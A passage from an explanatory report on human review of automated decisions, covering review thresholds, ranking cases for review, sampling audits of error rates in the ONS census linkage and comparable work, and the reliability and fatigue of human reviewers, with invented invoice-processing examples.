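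Sending fewer invoices to review means accepting more of them unchecked. A firm that has to remove only a few from review can choose those just below the threshold, where skipping the check loses least, but the loss per invoice increases as it removes more. At the original costs, a reading with a 0.96 chance of being right costs £8 on average if the firm accepts it and £6 if someone checks it, so skipping the check loses £2. For a reading with a 0.80 chance, skipping the check loses £34.

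A firm with a fixed limit on errors may not have this option. Wang and Rachev prove that if the reviews needed to stay within the limit exceed the reviewers' capacity, either the backlog grows without end or the firm breaks the limit. Adjusting the threshold cannot prevent this. The firm has to add reviewers or take on fewer tasks, for example by returning blurred invoices and asking for digital copies.

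Refusal is more important when an AI system acts on its own. *SARC* compares the expected wait for a reviewer with how long the action stays reversible. If the wait is longer, the organisation has to add reviewers, refer fewer actions, ban that type of action, or deny the request. Under *SARC*, the system must treat an action as denied if nobody can review it in time. Denial can also cause harm. For example, a payment that nobody approves may incur a late fee.

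If an organisation doesn't decide which cases to skip, its reviewers may decide for themselves. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, reviewers with a long queue check fewer outputs and spend less time on each. When risky outputs became more common in one of their examples, the minimum risk at which a reviewer would check an output rose from 11% to 33%. These results were calculated for ideal reviewers who weigh errors against delay, not observed in real ones. Even so, an organisation should write down its rule for busy periods and record which cases went unchecked, so that it can tell later how many errors it let through.

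### A threshold that doesn't fit the scores

A poorly chosen threshold can fill a queue with correct answers. For *RobustDefect-LLM*, Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya (2026) trained an image classifier to recognise six kinds of defect in steel. They decided in advance to send any image with a confidence below 0.90 to human review, without testing which threshold suited the classifier's scores. The classifier was right on 268 of 270 test images, but the rule sent 237 of them to review.

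| Confidence | Images | Errors | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 or more | 33 | 0 | Automatic |
| 0.60 to 0.90 | 223 | 0 | Review |
| Below 0.60 | 14 | 2 | Review |

The review queue contained both errors, but a cut-off of 0.60 would have caught them with 14 reviews instead of 237. For a factory with 10,000 such images a day and one minute per review, that would reduce the work from 146 hours a day to about nine. The classifier was underconfident. In the middle group, its average confidence was 80%, but every answer was right.

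0.60 may not be the right threshold for new images, because it was chosen using these images and is based on only two errors. Accuracy fell to 88% when Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya mildly degraded the images, and below 40% when they degraded them more heavily. The factory would need to label new images, including some of poor quality, and use those to choose a threshold. At the 0.90 threshold, all 33 automatic decisions were correct, but with so few decisions, the 95% interval for their accuracy runs from 89% to 100%.

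### Ranking the cases for review

When reviewers can check only a fixed number of cases, the obvious approach is to start with those most likely to be wrong. But a review is useful only if the reviewer can do something about the error, and some errors cost more or take longer to fix than others. The expected saving per hour is

chance of error × chance that the reviewer fixes it × cost of the error ÷ hours per review

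The figures below are invented.

| Case | Chance of error | Chance of a fix | Cost of error | Review time | Saving per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract summary | 50% | 20% | £500 | 60 minutes | £50 |
| Small blurred invoice | 40% | 90% | £50 | 5 minutes | £216 |
| Large clear invoice | 5% | 95% | £2,000 | 5 minutes | £1,140 |

Ranking by the saving per hour puts the large invoice first and the contract summary last, which is the reverse of ranking by the chance of error.

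Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested a ranking of this kind. They multiplied the probability of error by ease of repair and impact, then divided by the cost of the review, which they set the same for every case. Ease of repair depends on whether evidence for a correction is available and points to one clear correction. A wrong number scores 1.0 for ease of repair, because the reviewer can copy the right one from the source table. An answer that overstates the scope of a finding scores 0.09, because the source may show that the claim is too broad without showing how to reword it.

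They created 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims, and made half of them wrong on purpose. They then compared the new ranking with one based only on the probability of error, for a reviewer who could check 20% of the answers.

| Share of wrong answers | Ranked by risk | Ranked by review value |
|---|---|---|
| Not reviewed | 60.5% | 60.0% |
| Not repaired | 88.1% | 71.6% |

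The first row can't fall below 60%, because a budget of 144 reviews can cover at most 144 of the 360 wrong answers. Both rankings came close to that limit, so nearly every review went to a wrong answer. The rankings differed in the number of errors that the review could fix, which rose from about 43 to about 102.

The new ranking achieved this by favouring easy repairs. In one run it selected 93% of the wrong numbers and none of the answers with an overstated scope. It also left more of the serious errors unreviewed. When Park and colleagues weighted each wrong answer by its assumed impact, the unreviewed share rose from 54.9% to 66.8%.

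Whether that is a good trade depends on what reviewers can do. The repair measure doesn't count the benefit of withholding an answer that the reviewer can't correct. For example, a manager who finds a contract summary misleading can read the contract instead, which prevents the harm without repairing the summary. If reviewers can do this, the firm should rank cases using the chance that review prevents the harm instead of the chance that it fixes the answer. Serious errors will then move up the list.

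Half of the answers in the main test were wrong, far more than most firms would tolerate. When 5% were wrong, both rankings left about 16% of the wrong answers unreviewed, and the share left unrepaired fell from 63% to 55%, a smaller improvement than in the main test.

The new ranking's performance depends more on the assumed scores for ease of repair. When Park and colleagues raised the two components of those scores by 0.2, the new ranking left 88.8% of wrong answers unrepaired, slightly more than ranking by risk. With random changes of up to 0.3, it still did better than ranking by risk in 84% of trials. The test used artificial errors and fixed rules for which ones counted as repaired, and no human reviewers took part. It shows that the order of the queue can matter even when the error scores stay the same, but not how much a firm would gain. A firm could estimate its own gain by recording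 how long each of a few hundred reviews took and whether it led to a correction.

Reviewers who work down a ranked list also don't see the cases at the bottom, including errors that the software made with high confidence. They therefore have to spend some of their time on random checks. ONS planned about 33,500 checks to measure the quality of its matching, which would take over 900 hours at 36 an hour.

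## How are error rates audited after the decisions are made?

An audit estimates how many wrong decisions remain by having people check a random sample of all the decisions. The 2021 census linkage needed three samples, because software matched some survey records, clerks matched others, and the rest stayed unmatched. A sample of matches can reveal only false matches, so finding missed matches requires a sample of the unmatched records. Software and clerks also make false matches at such different rates that a combined rate would be a poor estimate for either.

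Auditors can't sample the unmatched records until all the matching is finished. As Shipsey and Edwards explain, a record that fails at one stage goes on to the next, so a match counts as missed only if the last stage also fails to find it. In that stage, clerks chose from a list of up to 15 census records that might match. A clerk could overlook the right record, or the software could leave it off the list. Auditors couldn't find a missing record by rereading the list, so ONS gave them a search screen that covered the whole census. Similarly, to find invoice lines that an AI system missed, an auditor has to read the invoice itself, not the system's output.

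### The 2021 census estimates

For each route, meaning each way a record could leave the process, ONS scaled up the errors in the sample:

estimated errors = total cases × errors found ÷ cases sampled

The table shows ONS's results for people, with its 95% intervals converted from percentages to numbers of records.

| Route | Total | Sampled | Errors found | Estimated errors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
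| Matched by software | 425,859 | 20,000 | 1 | 21 | 0 to 136 |
| Matched by clerks | 22,527 | 2,000 | 13 | 146 | 84 to 254 |
| Left unmatched | 12,221 | 800 | 12 | 184 | 102 to 323 |

The first two rows add up to 167 false matches among 448,386, a precision of 99.96%. The 184 missed matches imply a recall of 99.96%. Household matching met its 99.75% recall target more narrowly, with 99.78%.

Clerks made 5% of the matches but about 87% of the estimated false ones. They reviewed the hardest pairs, and they make mistakes that software doesn't. The 87% is rough because it depends on the single error auditors found among the 20,000 automatic matches. The clerks' share would have been 100% if the auditors had found no errors there and 77% if they had found two.

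Scaling each sample separately matters because ONS checked a larger share of the clerks' matches. The correct estimate is 0.037%, whereas pooling the samples gives 14 errors in 22,000, or 0.064%.

ONS's intervals agree with the Agresti-Coull method, which adds two errors and two correct cases to the sample before calculating the interval. For *x* errors in *n* cases,

*p* = (*x* + 2) ÷ (*n* + 4)

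interval = *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ (*n* + 4))

For the clerks' matches, *p* is 15 ÷ 2,004, or 0.75%, and the interval runs from 0.37% to 1.13%. Without the added cases, a sample with no errors would give an interval from zero to zero.

The overall upper limit for false matches is 390, the sum of the limits for software and clerks. Adding the limits is cautious, because both samples would have to be unlucky at once for the total to be that high. Even so, 390 is below the 448 that the precision target allowed. The upper limit for missed matches is 323, far below the allowance of about 1,120.

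### Deciding where to check

ONS planned to sample the software's matches and the clerks' matches separately, dividing each set into strata, or groups with different expected error rates. For unmatched records, it planned a simple random sample. A stratum in which nearly every match is correct varies little, so each check there reduces the uncertainty less. The standard deviation of a single check is *s* = √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the error rate. This is 0.003 for an error rate of 0.001% and 0.03 for a rate of 0.1%.

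Neyman allocation, which ONS calls optimal allocation, makes each stratum's sample proportional to its size multiplied by its standard deviation. If stratum *j* has *N*ⱼ cases and the total is *N*, the sample sizes are

*n* = (Σ *N*ⱼ*s*ⱼ)² ÷ (*N*² × *V*)

*n*ⱼ = *n* × *N*ⱼ*s*ⱼ ÷ Σ *N*ⱼ*s*ⱼ

where *V* is the square of the standard error that the agency will accept.

In the trial on 2011 data, about 222,000 pairs satisfied a fixed rule but scored in the review band. Edwards split these pairs by score and, to be safe, used error rates roughly double those from the trial.

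| Stratum | Pairs | Assumed error rate | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher scores | 205,000 | 0.001% | 11,090 |
| Lower scores | 17,000 | 0.1% | 9,192 |

The lower-scoring stratum has 8% of the pairs but gets 45% of the checks. If each stratum's sample were proportional to its size, the same standard error would require about 61,000 checks instead of 20,282.

The plan stratified clerks' matches by the stage of matching. In rehearsals, about 10% of the matches that clerks picked from the list of 15 candidates were false, compared with 0.4% of those they made by reviewing individual pairs. The plan therefore sampled 22% of the matches from the list and 5% of those from individual pairs.

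The formula requires error rates that the audit has not yet measured. ONS could use the 2011 matches. Without such data, an agency can begin with a small pilot, as Thomson and Wray (2026) suggest in *Pilot Samples for Estimation of Linkage Error*. They found that about 30 cases per stratum were enough to distinguish high-variance strata from low-variance ones. For the same total number of checks, a pilot followed by Neyman allocation gave a margin of error of 0.85 percentage points, compared with 0.93 for proportional allocation. It would therefore take about 16% fewer checks to match the margin from proportional allocation.

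A pilot sample of 30 works less well when errors are rare. If 1% of the decisions in a stratum are wrong, the pilot has a 74% chance of finding no errors, and the formula would then assign that stratum no further checks. An agency should set a minimum sample for every stratum.

Sampling by score is an older idea. Guiver's *Sampling-Based Clerical Review Methods in Probabilistic Linking* (2011) proposed acceptance sampling to reduce clerical review. Clerks check a sample from a batch of pairs, and the agency accepts the whole batch if the sample has few enough errors. In 2016, Dasylva and colleagues at Statistics Canada used Neyman allocation to divide the sample among score groups, but only for pairs above a cut-off.

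Boyd, Guiver and colleagues, in *A Simple Sampling Method for Estimating the Accuracy of Large Scale Record Linkage Projects*, sampled below the acceptance threshold too, so that they could estimate missed matches. They linked artificial records whose true matches they knew, divided the pairs into 31 batches by score, and drew 100 from each. A fixed number is less efficient than Neyman allocation but needs no advance estimate of the error rates. The variance of the estimated number of errors in a batch is

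*N*² × (1 − *n*/*N*) × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ (*n* − 1)

where *N* is the batch size, *n* the sample size and *p* the error rate in the sample. The variances of separate batches add up, so the square root of their sum gives the standard error of the total.

The estimates of precision and recall were close to the true values. However, the reviewers could see each pair's score, which may have made them less inclined to question pairs that scored highly.

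### Deciding when the matching is good enough

Before relying on the last stage of matching, ONS needed to know whether it missed too many matches. The recall target allowed 0.25% of true matches to be missing, or one for every 399 found. The highest acceptable miss rate among unmatched records was therefore

number matched ÷ (399 × number unmatched)

In 2011 there were 649,944 matches and 59,527 unmatched records. Given those figures, ONS could tolerate up to 1,629 missed matches, about 2.7% of the unmatched records.

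Under Shipsey and Edwards's strategy, ONS would take a sample of 800 unmatched records and search for matches that had been missed. If there were more than 18, it would improve the software or retrain the clerks, then repeat the search with a new sample until it found 18 or fewer.

The number 18 came from a Bayesian calculation, which starts with a probability for every possible miss rate and updates the probabilities as results arrive. A beta distribution describes them. Beta(1, 1) treats all rates as equally likely. After *z* misses in *N* records, the update is

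Beta(*a*, *b*) → Beta(*a* + *z*, *b* + *N* − *z*)

Finding 18 misses in a sample of 800 updates a Beta(1, 1) prior to Beta(19, 783), which has a mean of 2.4%. That alone would not prove that the target had been met, because it leaves about a one in four chance that the true rate is above 2.7%. ONS wanted a 95% probability that the rate was below the limit, and planned to use the result as the prior for a larger final sample.

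A miss rate just below the limit takes many checks to confirm. ONS calculated that the final sample would be about 2,000 records after 18 misses, 3,200 after 19 and 9,000 after 20. Searching the census was the clerks' slowest task, so at 19 or 20 misses it made more sense to improve the matching first.

The rule of 18 was for tuning and depended on the 2011 figures. In 2021 only 12,221 records stayed unmatched, so the acceptable miss rate was 448,386 ÷ (399 × 12,221), or 9.2%. About 60 misses in 800 would have been acceptable, and the final sample had 12.

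A firm can use the same calculation for an AI system, but must reset the prior to Beta(1, 1) when it replaces the model. Otherwise, results from the old model could make the new one look better or worse than it is.

### When a sample has no errors

A sample with no errors doesn't show that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the sample leaves plausible:

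*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

This approximation, called the rule of three, gives the earlier figure of about 3,000 checks without an error for a firm that wants 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of outputs are wrong. If the firm finds one error, it needs about 4,700 checks in total.

A good system can easily fail such a test. If its true error rate is 0.05%, half the limit, the chance of finding no errors in 3,000 checks is only 22%. A firm should choose a sample large enough that the system can pass with a few errors, and fix the size in advance. If the firm keeps checking until the result looks good, the 95% confidence level no longer applies.

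The rule also explains why ONS checked as many as 20,000 automatic matches, among which it found one error. A sample of 2,000 with no errors would still have been consistent with an error rate of 0.15%. At that rate, about 640 of the 425,859 matches would be false, which is more than the precision target allowed for software and clerks together.

ONS used the rule of three in a 2023 report on linking the census to the Personal Demographics Service, a register of NHS patients. Where a large sample from a stratum had no errors, ONS set the upper limit for the error rate at 3 divided by the sample size. Where a small sample had none, it set both the lower and upper limits at zero. The upper limit should be higher for small samples, because they are weaker evidence that errors are rare. For example, an error rate of 14% is still plausible after 20 checks find no errors.

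The NHS linkage shows how uncertain a high precision estimate can be. ONS estimated a precision of 99.95%, or about 29,000 false links among 56 million, but the lower end of the interval was 98.54%, or about 820,000 false links. ONS had spread 7,447 checks over 35 matching rules, an average of 213 each, and one rule had made 24 million links. If ONS had checked 213 of that rule's links and found no errors, the rule could still have made about 340,000 false links.

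ONS did not sample links from the two strictest rules because it assumed they were all correct. Those rules made another 24 million links. If 0.1% of them were false, the 24,000 extra errors would nearly double the error estimate. The assumption is probably close to the truth, but ONS could have tested it by checking 3,000 of these links.

### An audit design with a consistent error

Lam, Imaz Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Ambiguity-Aware Clerical Review*, published a more detailed sampling framework in August 2026. It divides pairs by score, by which fields agree, by gender and by how many plausible matches each record has. Instead of minimising the uncertainty of one overall figure, it sets a margin of error for each part of the score range. The sample size for a stratum of *N* pairs is

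*n* = *z*²*p*(1 − *p*)*N* ÷ (*z*²*p*(1 − *p*) + *w*²(*N* − 1))

where *p* is the expected match rate, *w* the margin of error and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If the total exceeds the budget, the agency multiplies all the margins by the same factor until it fits.

Lam and colleagues tested the framework on 50,000 historical records with known matches, from which Splink produced 478,307 candidate pairs. One version of the framework sent 22.9% of the pairs to review and another sent 7.2%. The researchers divided the pairs into ten score bands, and the table shows five of them.

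| Score band | Average probability from Splink | True match rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 27% |
| 6 | 2% | 71% |
| 7 | 15% | 73% |
| 8 | 71% | 89% |
| 9 | 98% | 98% |

Block describes Elections Canada's alternative to an audit, which is to estimate missed matches by adding up the match probabilities of rejected pairs. With Splink's probabilities, this method would produce a large underestimate, because they were far too low in the middle of the range. It would predict about 1,100 matches among the 53,107 pairs in band 6, when there were actually about 37,900.

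The low probabilities also distort the sample sizes. For planning, Lam and colleagues raised any probability below 5% to 5%. If band 6 were a single stratum with a 5-point margin, the formula would give 73 checks at 5% and about 315 at the true match rate. With 73 checks, the actual margin would be about 10 points.

A bigger problem is that the overall results appear to be biased. Over five runs with different random samples, the estimated match rate for all pairs was wrong by an average of 4.24 percentage points in the larger version, with a maximum of 4.28. In the smaller version, the average was 9.32 points and the maximum 9.36. Sampling noise would have made the error vary much more between runs.

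The size of the errors supports the same conclusion. A simple random sample as large as the cheaper version's would have a standard error of about 0.3 points. The errors within the bands average 9.4 points when weighted by band size, almost the same as the overall error, so nearly all of them must be in the same direction. The estimates must have been too high in the lowest bands. In band 2, for instance, the true match rate was 1% and the average error was 10 points.

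Lam and colleagues describe their estimators as unbiased and do not explain the stable error. One possible cause is that the calculation gave small, heavily sampled strata more weight than their size justified, although the published formulas weight them correctly. Until someone finds the cause, the framework is safer for choosing cases to review than for estimating an overall match rate.

An agency can check its audit for bias by running it several times on data with known answers. If the estimates cluster around the wrong value, a larger sample won't fix them. The agency can also draw a small simple random sample alongside the more complicated one and see whether the two estimates agree.

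### Errors in subgroups

To find groups whose records were linked less often, ONS compared the people it had linked to NHS records with everyone in the census. The table shows the number of people linked in each group, divided by the number expected if ONS had linked that group at the overall rate.

| Group | Share of expected links |
|---|---|
| Chinese | 88.7% |
| Aged 20 to 29 | 90.2% |
| Inner London | 95.5% |
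| Black | 95.5% |
| Cardiff | 96.0% |
| Men | 99.2% |
| White | 101.5% |
| Aged 70 to 79 | 105.1% |

A group's linkage rate can be low because the software missed matches or because some people had no NHS record to find. ONS notes that young men have less contact with public services and that migrants may not register with a doctor immediately. It also thinks the linkage is probably better at matching Western names. To separate these causes, auditors would have to search for the records of unlinked people from each group.

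ONS's *Quality issues related to linkage of administrative data* notes that diabetes is common among Asian people in the UK, so a linked dataset that leaves out many of them will make diabetes look like a smaller problem than it is.

Clerks reduced this bias in the 2021 census linkage. A larger share of their matches came from areas where people are hard to count, and ONS found similar patterns for ethnicity. Without clerical review, recall would have fallen most among the people the census was already most likely to miss.

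A general audit sample usually contains too few cases from a small group to measure that group's error rate. If 5% of invoices are scans, a random sample of 3,000 includes about 150 of them. Even if all 150 are correct, the error rate for scans could be 2%. To show that it is below 0.5%, the firm would have to check about 600 scans. When it calculates the overall error rate, it should weight the results for scans by their 5% share of invoices.

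Comparing two groups takes still more checks. If a firm finds error rates of 2% and 4% in samples of 300 each, the difference is 2 points with a margin of error of about 2.7 points, so there may be no real difference. With 1,200 checks each, the margin would be about 1.4 points.

Sometimes auditors can't tell whether a decision was right. ONS describes a man whose surname, address and recorded year of birth differ between two records. In census data, his marital status and a child in both households show that both records belong to the same man, who has divorced. Administrative records often lack those details, so when ONS linked the census to an index built from such records, it reported the precision of clerks' links as 95.6% in the best case and 92.2% in the worst. An AI audit can do the same by letting auditors answer "can't tell" and calculating the error rate twice, counting those cases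 first as right and then as wrong.

### Checking by an independent route

ONS also checked for missed matches using its Longitudinal Study, which follows people born on four secret dates of the year, about 1% of the population. NHS Digital linked these people's census records and survey records separately to NHS records. If a census record and a survey record led to the same person in the study, the original census linkage should also have matched them. ONS found 5,528 such matches, of which the original linkage had missed three. That implies a recall of 99.95%, almost the same as the main audit's estimate.

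The check is useful because it did not depend on ONS's list of candidates or its clerks' searches. It was not completely independent, though, because NHS Digital also relied on names, birth dates and postcodes, so bad data could make both linkages fail. The check also could not include people whose birth date was missing from the survey, as it was for about 12% of responses in 2011.

A firm could compare its invoice records with suppliers' monthly statements in the same way. If it checks only the invoices whose numbers end in two digits it has kept secret, it checks about 1% of them, and nobody processing the invoices knows which ones it will check.

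Labels from the normal review queue can't replace these samples. Reviewers see the cases with the lowest scores, so the share they correct is much higher than the system's overall error rate. If a firm labels only readings that score below its threshold, it can learn that the threshold should be lower, but not that it should be higher.

The recall estimate for the NHS linkage has a similar gap. ONS estimated a recall of 99.99%, but it looked for missed matches only among pairs that Splink had scored and rejected. About 2.4 million census records had no link. Many of those people may not have had an NHS record, but some may have had one that the software never compared with their census record, and checking rejected pairs cannot find those misses.

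### An audit plan for 100,000 outputs a month

Suppose an AI system processes 100,000 invoices a month. It accepts 80,000 readings automatically, sends 15,000 to reviewers, and reports that the other 5,000 documents contain no amount to pay. The firm divides the automatic readings into those with very high scores and those nearer the threshold. The results below are invented.

| Route | Total | Expected error rate | Sample | Errors found | Estimated errors | 95% interval |
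|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, very high score | 60,000 | 0.1% | 2,000 | 2 | 60 | 3 to 237 |
| Accepted, nearer threshold | 20,000 | 1% | 800 | 9 | 225 | 113 to 434 |
| Accepted after review | 15,000 | 2% | 800 | 15 | 281 | 168 to 466 |
| No amount found | 5,000 | 4% | 400 | 14 | 175 | 103 to 293 |

Neyman allocation would split the 3,600 checks of accepted readings almost equally among the first three routes. The firm instead assigns 2,000 of them to the very high scores, because a small rise in their error rate would affect many payments and be hard to notice.

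The 95,000 accepted readings contain an estimated 566 errors, a rate of 0.60%. The variance formula from Boyd and colleagues gives a margin of about 215 errors, so the rate is probably between 0.37% and 0.82%. Half of the errors are in readings that a person has checked, so an audit of the automatic readings alone would have missed them.

The firm also checks 200 readings that only just passed the threshold and 300 scans, but leaves these out of the overall estimate. All 4,500 checks take 375 hours at 12 an hour, compared with 1,250 hours for the review queue. A computer picks the cases at random. The auditors were not the original reviewers and can't see the score or the earlier verdict. For the "no amount" route, they read the whole document.

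The audit supplies a figure that the firm needs for its threshold. Under the earlier cost rule, with a £4 review and a £200 error, it should accept a reading if the chance of an error is no more than 2% plus the error rate after review. The firm had assumed that this rate was 1%, but the audit found 1.9%. The limit therefore rises from 3% to 3.9%, and the firm can accept slightly riskier readings because its reviewers are less reliable than it thought. (It may prefer to improve the reviewing.)

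Monthly results vary by chance, so the firm should decide in advance what will make it act.

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| 14 or more errors in the 200 readings just above the threshold | Label new cases across the score range and set a higher threshold |
| Six or more errors in the 2,000 very high scores | Find what the errors have in common and send similar invoices to review |
| A clearly higher error rate for scans than for other invoices | Set a separate threshold for scans |
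| A jump in the share of readings below the threshold | Check a new sample immediately |
| A new model, scanner or major invoice layout | Label new cases before accepting any automatically |

If the error rate just above the threshold were exactly 3.9%, the chance of 14 or more errors in 200 would be 2.6%, or about one false alarm every three years. If the error rate among the very high scores were the expected 0.1%, the chance of six or more errors would be 1.7%. Raising the threshold would do little to reduce errors among those very high scores.

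The firm should test any new threshold on a fresh sample. With a Beta(1, 1) prior, finding three or fewer errors in 800 accepted readings would make the firm 95% sure that the error rate is below 1%. If it finds four or more errors, it should keep sending the affected invoices to reviewers while it checks a larger sample.

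## How reliable are human reviewers, and what does fatigue do to them?

In ONS's audit, 0.65% of the clerks' matches were false, compared with 0.005% of the software's. The clerks were deciding the pairs that the software couldn't settle, so this 130-fold difference doesn't mean they were less reliable. The invented figures below show what might happen if the clerks and the software each decided every pair.

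| Pairs | Number | Errors if software decides | Errors if clerks decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9,000 | 1 | 9 |
| Hard | 1,000 | 100 | 20 |

If the software decides the easy pairs and clerks decide the hard ones, the clerks' error rate is 2%, the software's is about 0.01%, and together they make 21 errors. Without the clerks there would be 101 errors. If clerks decided every pair there would be 29, because people also make mistakes on easy pairs.

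In *More efficient manual review of automatically transcribed tabular data* (2023), two people each checked images that were among the hardest for a machine-learning model to transcribe. Both accepted the model's label for only 34% of the images, and they disagreed with each other on 8.9%. At least one of them was wrong in each disagreement, so their average error rate was at least about 4.5%. That is high for a reviewer, but the model was probably wrong on more than half of the same images.

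The researchers also showed each reviewer an average of 179 images twice. Three of the seven reviewers labeled every repeated image the same way both times, and the other four changed only two or three labels. Reviewers thus agreed with themselves much more than with each other. If the repeated images were about as hard as the others, many of the errors came from settled habits, such as always reading a certain squiggle as a 7. Asking the same person again won't reveal such errors, just as asking a model the same question again often doesn't.

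Research on record linkage often assumes that reviewers are accurate. *Optimal Estimating Equation for Logistic Regression with Linked Data* (2017) assumes for simplicity that clerks make no errors. Gupta, Kasthurirathne and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for a consistent and reproducible evaluation of manual review*, report that hospitals and researchers have no systematic approach to reviewing matched patient records, and that earlier studies did not describe their reviews adequately. They cite findings that people rejected 15% to 37% of the links made by software, but these rates don't show whether the people or the software were right.

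### How often matchers disagree

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Evaluation of Matching Error* describes a much larger test. After matching the 2000 census to its follow-up survey, the Bureau had staff match the records again in about 2,260 small areas containing 70,000 homes. The new matchers were among its better-trained staff and could not see the original results. When the two results differed, one of the Bureau's most experienced analysts reviewed both and decided.

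The results differed for 0.46% of the people in the survey, down from 1.55% in 1990. By 2000 the Bureau had moved all the matching to one site, given clerks a computer system and automated its quality checks. However, the 0.46% includes easy cases. The US Congress's audit office, GAO, reported in *2000 Census* (2002) that the computer settled about two-thirds of the records. If all the disagreements were among the rest, their disagreement rate would be about 1.4%.

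Missed matches far outnumbered false ones. Of the people originally left unmatched, 2.1% turned out to have a match, while only 0.04% of those originally matched turned out to have none. One likely reason is that a matcher can miss a match by not searching far enough, and the Bureau found that matchers did make errors when searching neighbouring blocks. Because the two kinds of error did not cancel out, matching errors raised the population estimate by about 484,000, with a standard error of 93,000.

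They also affected some people more than others. The increase was statistically significant in only two of 16 population groups, both made up of people in larger metropolitan areas who did not own their homes. For one of the two, the estimate was about 0.4% too high, compared with 0.2% nationally.

These figures may understate the errors. The Bureau notes that matchers often discussed difficult cases with one another, so the second matcher might already have heard the first one's reasoning. Matchers who have discussed a case will agree more often, whether or not they are right.

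Sometimes reviewers can't tell which match is correct. GAO describes a household in which the census listed two daughters and the survey listed one, called Buffy. The father confirmed that Buffy was a nickname for one of his daughters but refused to say which. Matchers linked Buffy to one of them and treated the other as missed by the survey. A second matcher could have been just as careful and chosen the other daughter.

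A high rate of agreement can be less impressive than it looks. Suppose two reviewers each check 100 invoice readings and reject two, but never the same two. They agree on 96 readings, although they do not agree on a single error. Gupta and colleagues recommend Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who each rejected 2% of readings at random would agree 96.08% of the time (0.98² + 0.02²). Kappa is therefore slightly below zero here, so the reviewers agreed no more often than they would have by chance. If they had rejected the same two readings, kappa would be 1.

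### Two reviews and a third opinion

ONS's practice of getting a third opinion when two clerks disagreed made each decision a "best of three". If each clerk is wrong with probability *e* and their errors are independent, the final decision is wrong in two situations. Either the first two clerks are both wrong, or they disagree and the third is wrong:

*e*² + 2*e*(1 − *e*) × *e* = 3*e*² − 2*e*³

| Error rate of one clerk | Error rate after best of three | Average reviews per pair |
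|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03% | 2.02 |
| 5% | 0.7% | 2.10 |
| 10% | 2.8% | 2.18 |
| 20% | 10.4% | 2.32 |
| 40% | 35.2% | 2.48 |

The rule helps least on the pairs that clerks find hardest. At 50% it doesn't help at all, and above 50% it makes the result worse.

Whether best of three is worth the money depends on the cost of an error and the reviewers' error rate. At the earlier figures of £4 for a review and £200 for a wrong payment, and including the expected loss from errors, a single review costs £14 an invoice if reviewers have a 5% error rate, and best of three costs £9.83. If the error rate is 1%, a single review costs £6 and best of three £8.14. The two policies cost the same at an error rate of about 2.2%.

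All this assumes the clerks' errors are independent. Suppose 2% of pairs mislead every clerk, and each clerk also makes independent errors on about 3% of the rest, so each clerk's error rate is still 5%. Best of three then leaves 2.3% of decisions wrong, three times as many as the formula predicts. The third clerk never sees the misleading pairs, because the first two agree on them. The first two also disagree less often, on 5.8% of pairs instead of 9.5%, so a manager who watched only the disagreement rate would think the clerks had improved.

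A majority vote among three clerks helps less when their errors are concentrated on the hard pairs. If each clerk is wrong on 41% of the hardest tenth of pairs and 1% of the others, the average error rate is 5%. The vote reduces it only to 3.7%, even if the clerks never influence each other.

Poor training can lead reviewers to make the same mistake. In the July 2020 test that Shipsey and Edwards report, some clerks mistakenly thought the "same person" button also added someone to a household. If two of these clerks had reviewed the same household, they would have agreed on the wrong answer.

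Experts are more likely to catch such mistakes, and ONS had them recheck about 15% of clerks' matches. Even if the experts caught every error in a random 15%, about 85% of the errors would remain. The checks were probably more useful for finding clerks who needed further training, which ONS then gave them. ONS planned to check more of a new clerk's decisions until an expert was satisfied with them.

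At the US Census Bureau, senior staff reviewed a random quarter of the work of clerks with an error rate below 4%, and all the work of other clerks. About 98% of clerks qualified for the partial review in the first phase, and reviewers changed fewer than 1% of decisions. But nobody reviewed the work of the most senior analysts, who handled the cases that others had referred to them. A programming error also made some clerks who had failed the checks appear to have passed, so managers had to assign reviews by hand for two days.

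A firm that ranks reviewers by error rate should allow for the difficulty of their cases. Lam and colleagues measure how ambiguous a record is by its effective number of plausible matches, exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*), where *p* is each candidate's share of the total match probability. Three equally likely candidates give 3, while one candidate with 98% and two with 1% each give about 1.1. Lam and colleagues use the measure to choose pairs for review, but a manager could use it to compare reviewers on records of similar ambiguity.

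ONS's clerks could also press a "send to expert" button when they were unsure. In the July 2020 test, they used it inconsistently. Clerks comparing individual records rarely pressed it, even when the observers thought they should have, while others sent in the same question several times a day. Clerks said they wanted immediate answers but did not feel confident enough to ask. The researchers suggested giving each clerk an expert "buddy" and keeping an open call for questions. ONS provided an undo button for slips, where a clerk knows the answer but clicks the wrong button.

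### A full day of matching

The same test is ONS's main evidence on fatigue. The five clerks either chose their own breaks or took 15 minutes off every hour, with 45 minutes for lunch.

The clerks seemed alert for the first half hour and then showed signs of boredom, although their early alertness may have been due to being watched. They looked more tired after lunch, whichever break schedule they had. Most slowed slightly right after lunch, but later in the afternoon some sped up and others slowed further.

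Clerks on the fixed schedule said that a break after an hour interrupted them in the morning but was welcome in the afternoon. Clerks who chose their own breaks worked 31 minutes longer before the first one. Their morning and afternoon breaks averaged nine minutes. Breaks on the fixed schedule averaged 18 minutes, which those clerks found too long.

The researchers recommended letting clerks choose their own breaks, or else giving them one every 90 minutes in the morning and every 60 in the afternoon, with 45 to 60 minutes for lunch. They also suggested trying a change of task for clerks who lost concentration in the afternoon.

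The test had no accuracy data, so it doesn't show how long clerks can work before their accuracy declines, although Shipsey and Edwards cite it for that. The observers thought that accuracy did not change around breaks, but they had not checked the decisions. The researchers also warned that five people were too few for statistical conclusions. The schedule is a sensible guess about comfort and speed. A firm can find out when its own reviewers start making more mistakes by recording the time of every decision and comparing audited error rates by hour. It would need to assign cases at random so that the afternoon's are no harder than the morning's.

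### One dangerous command per session

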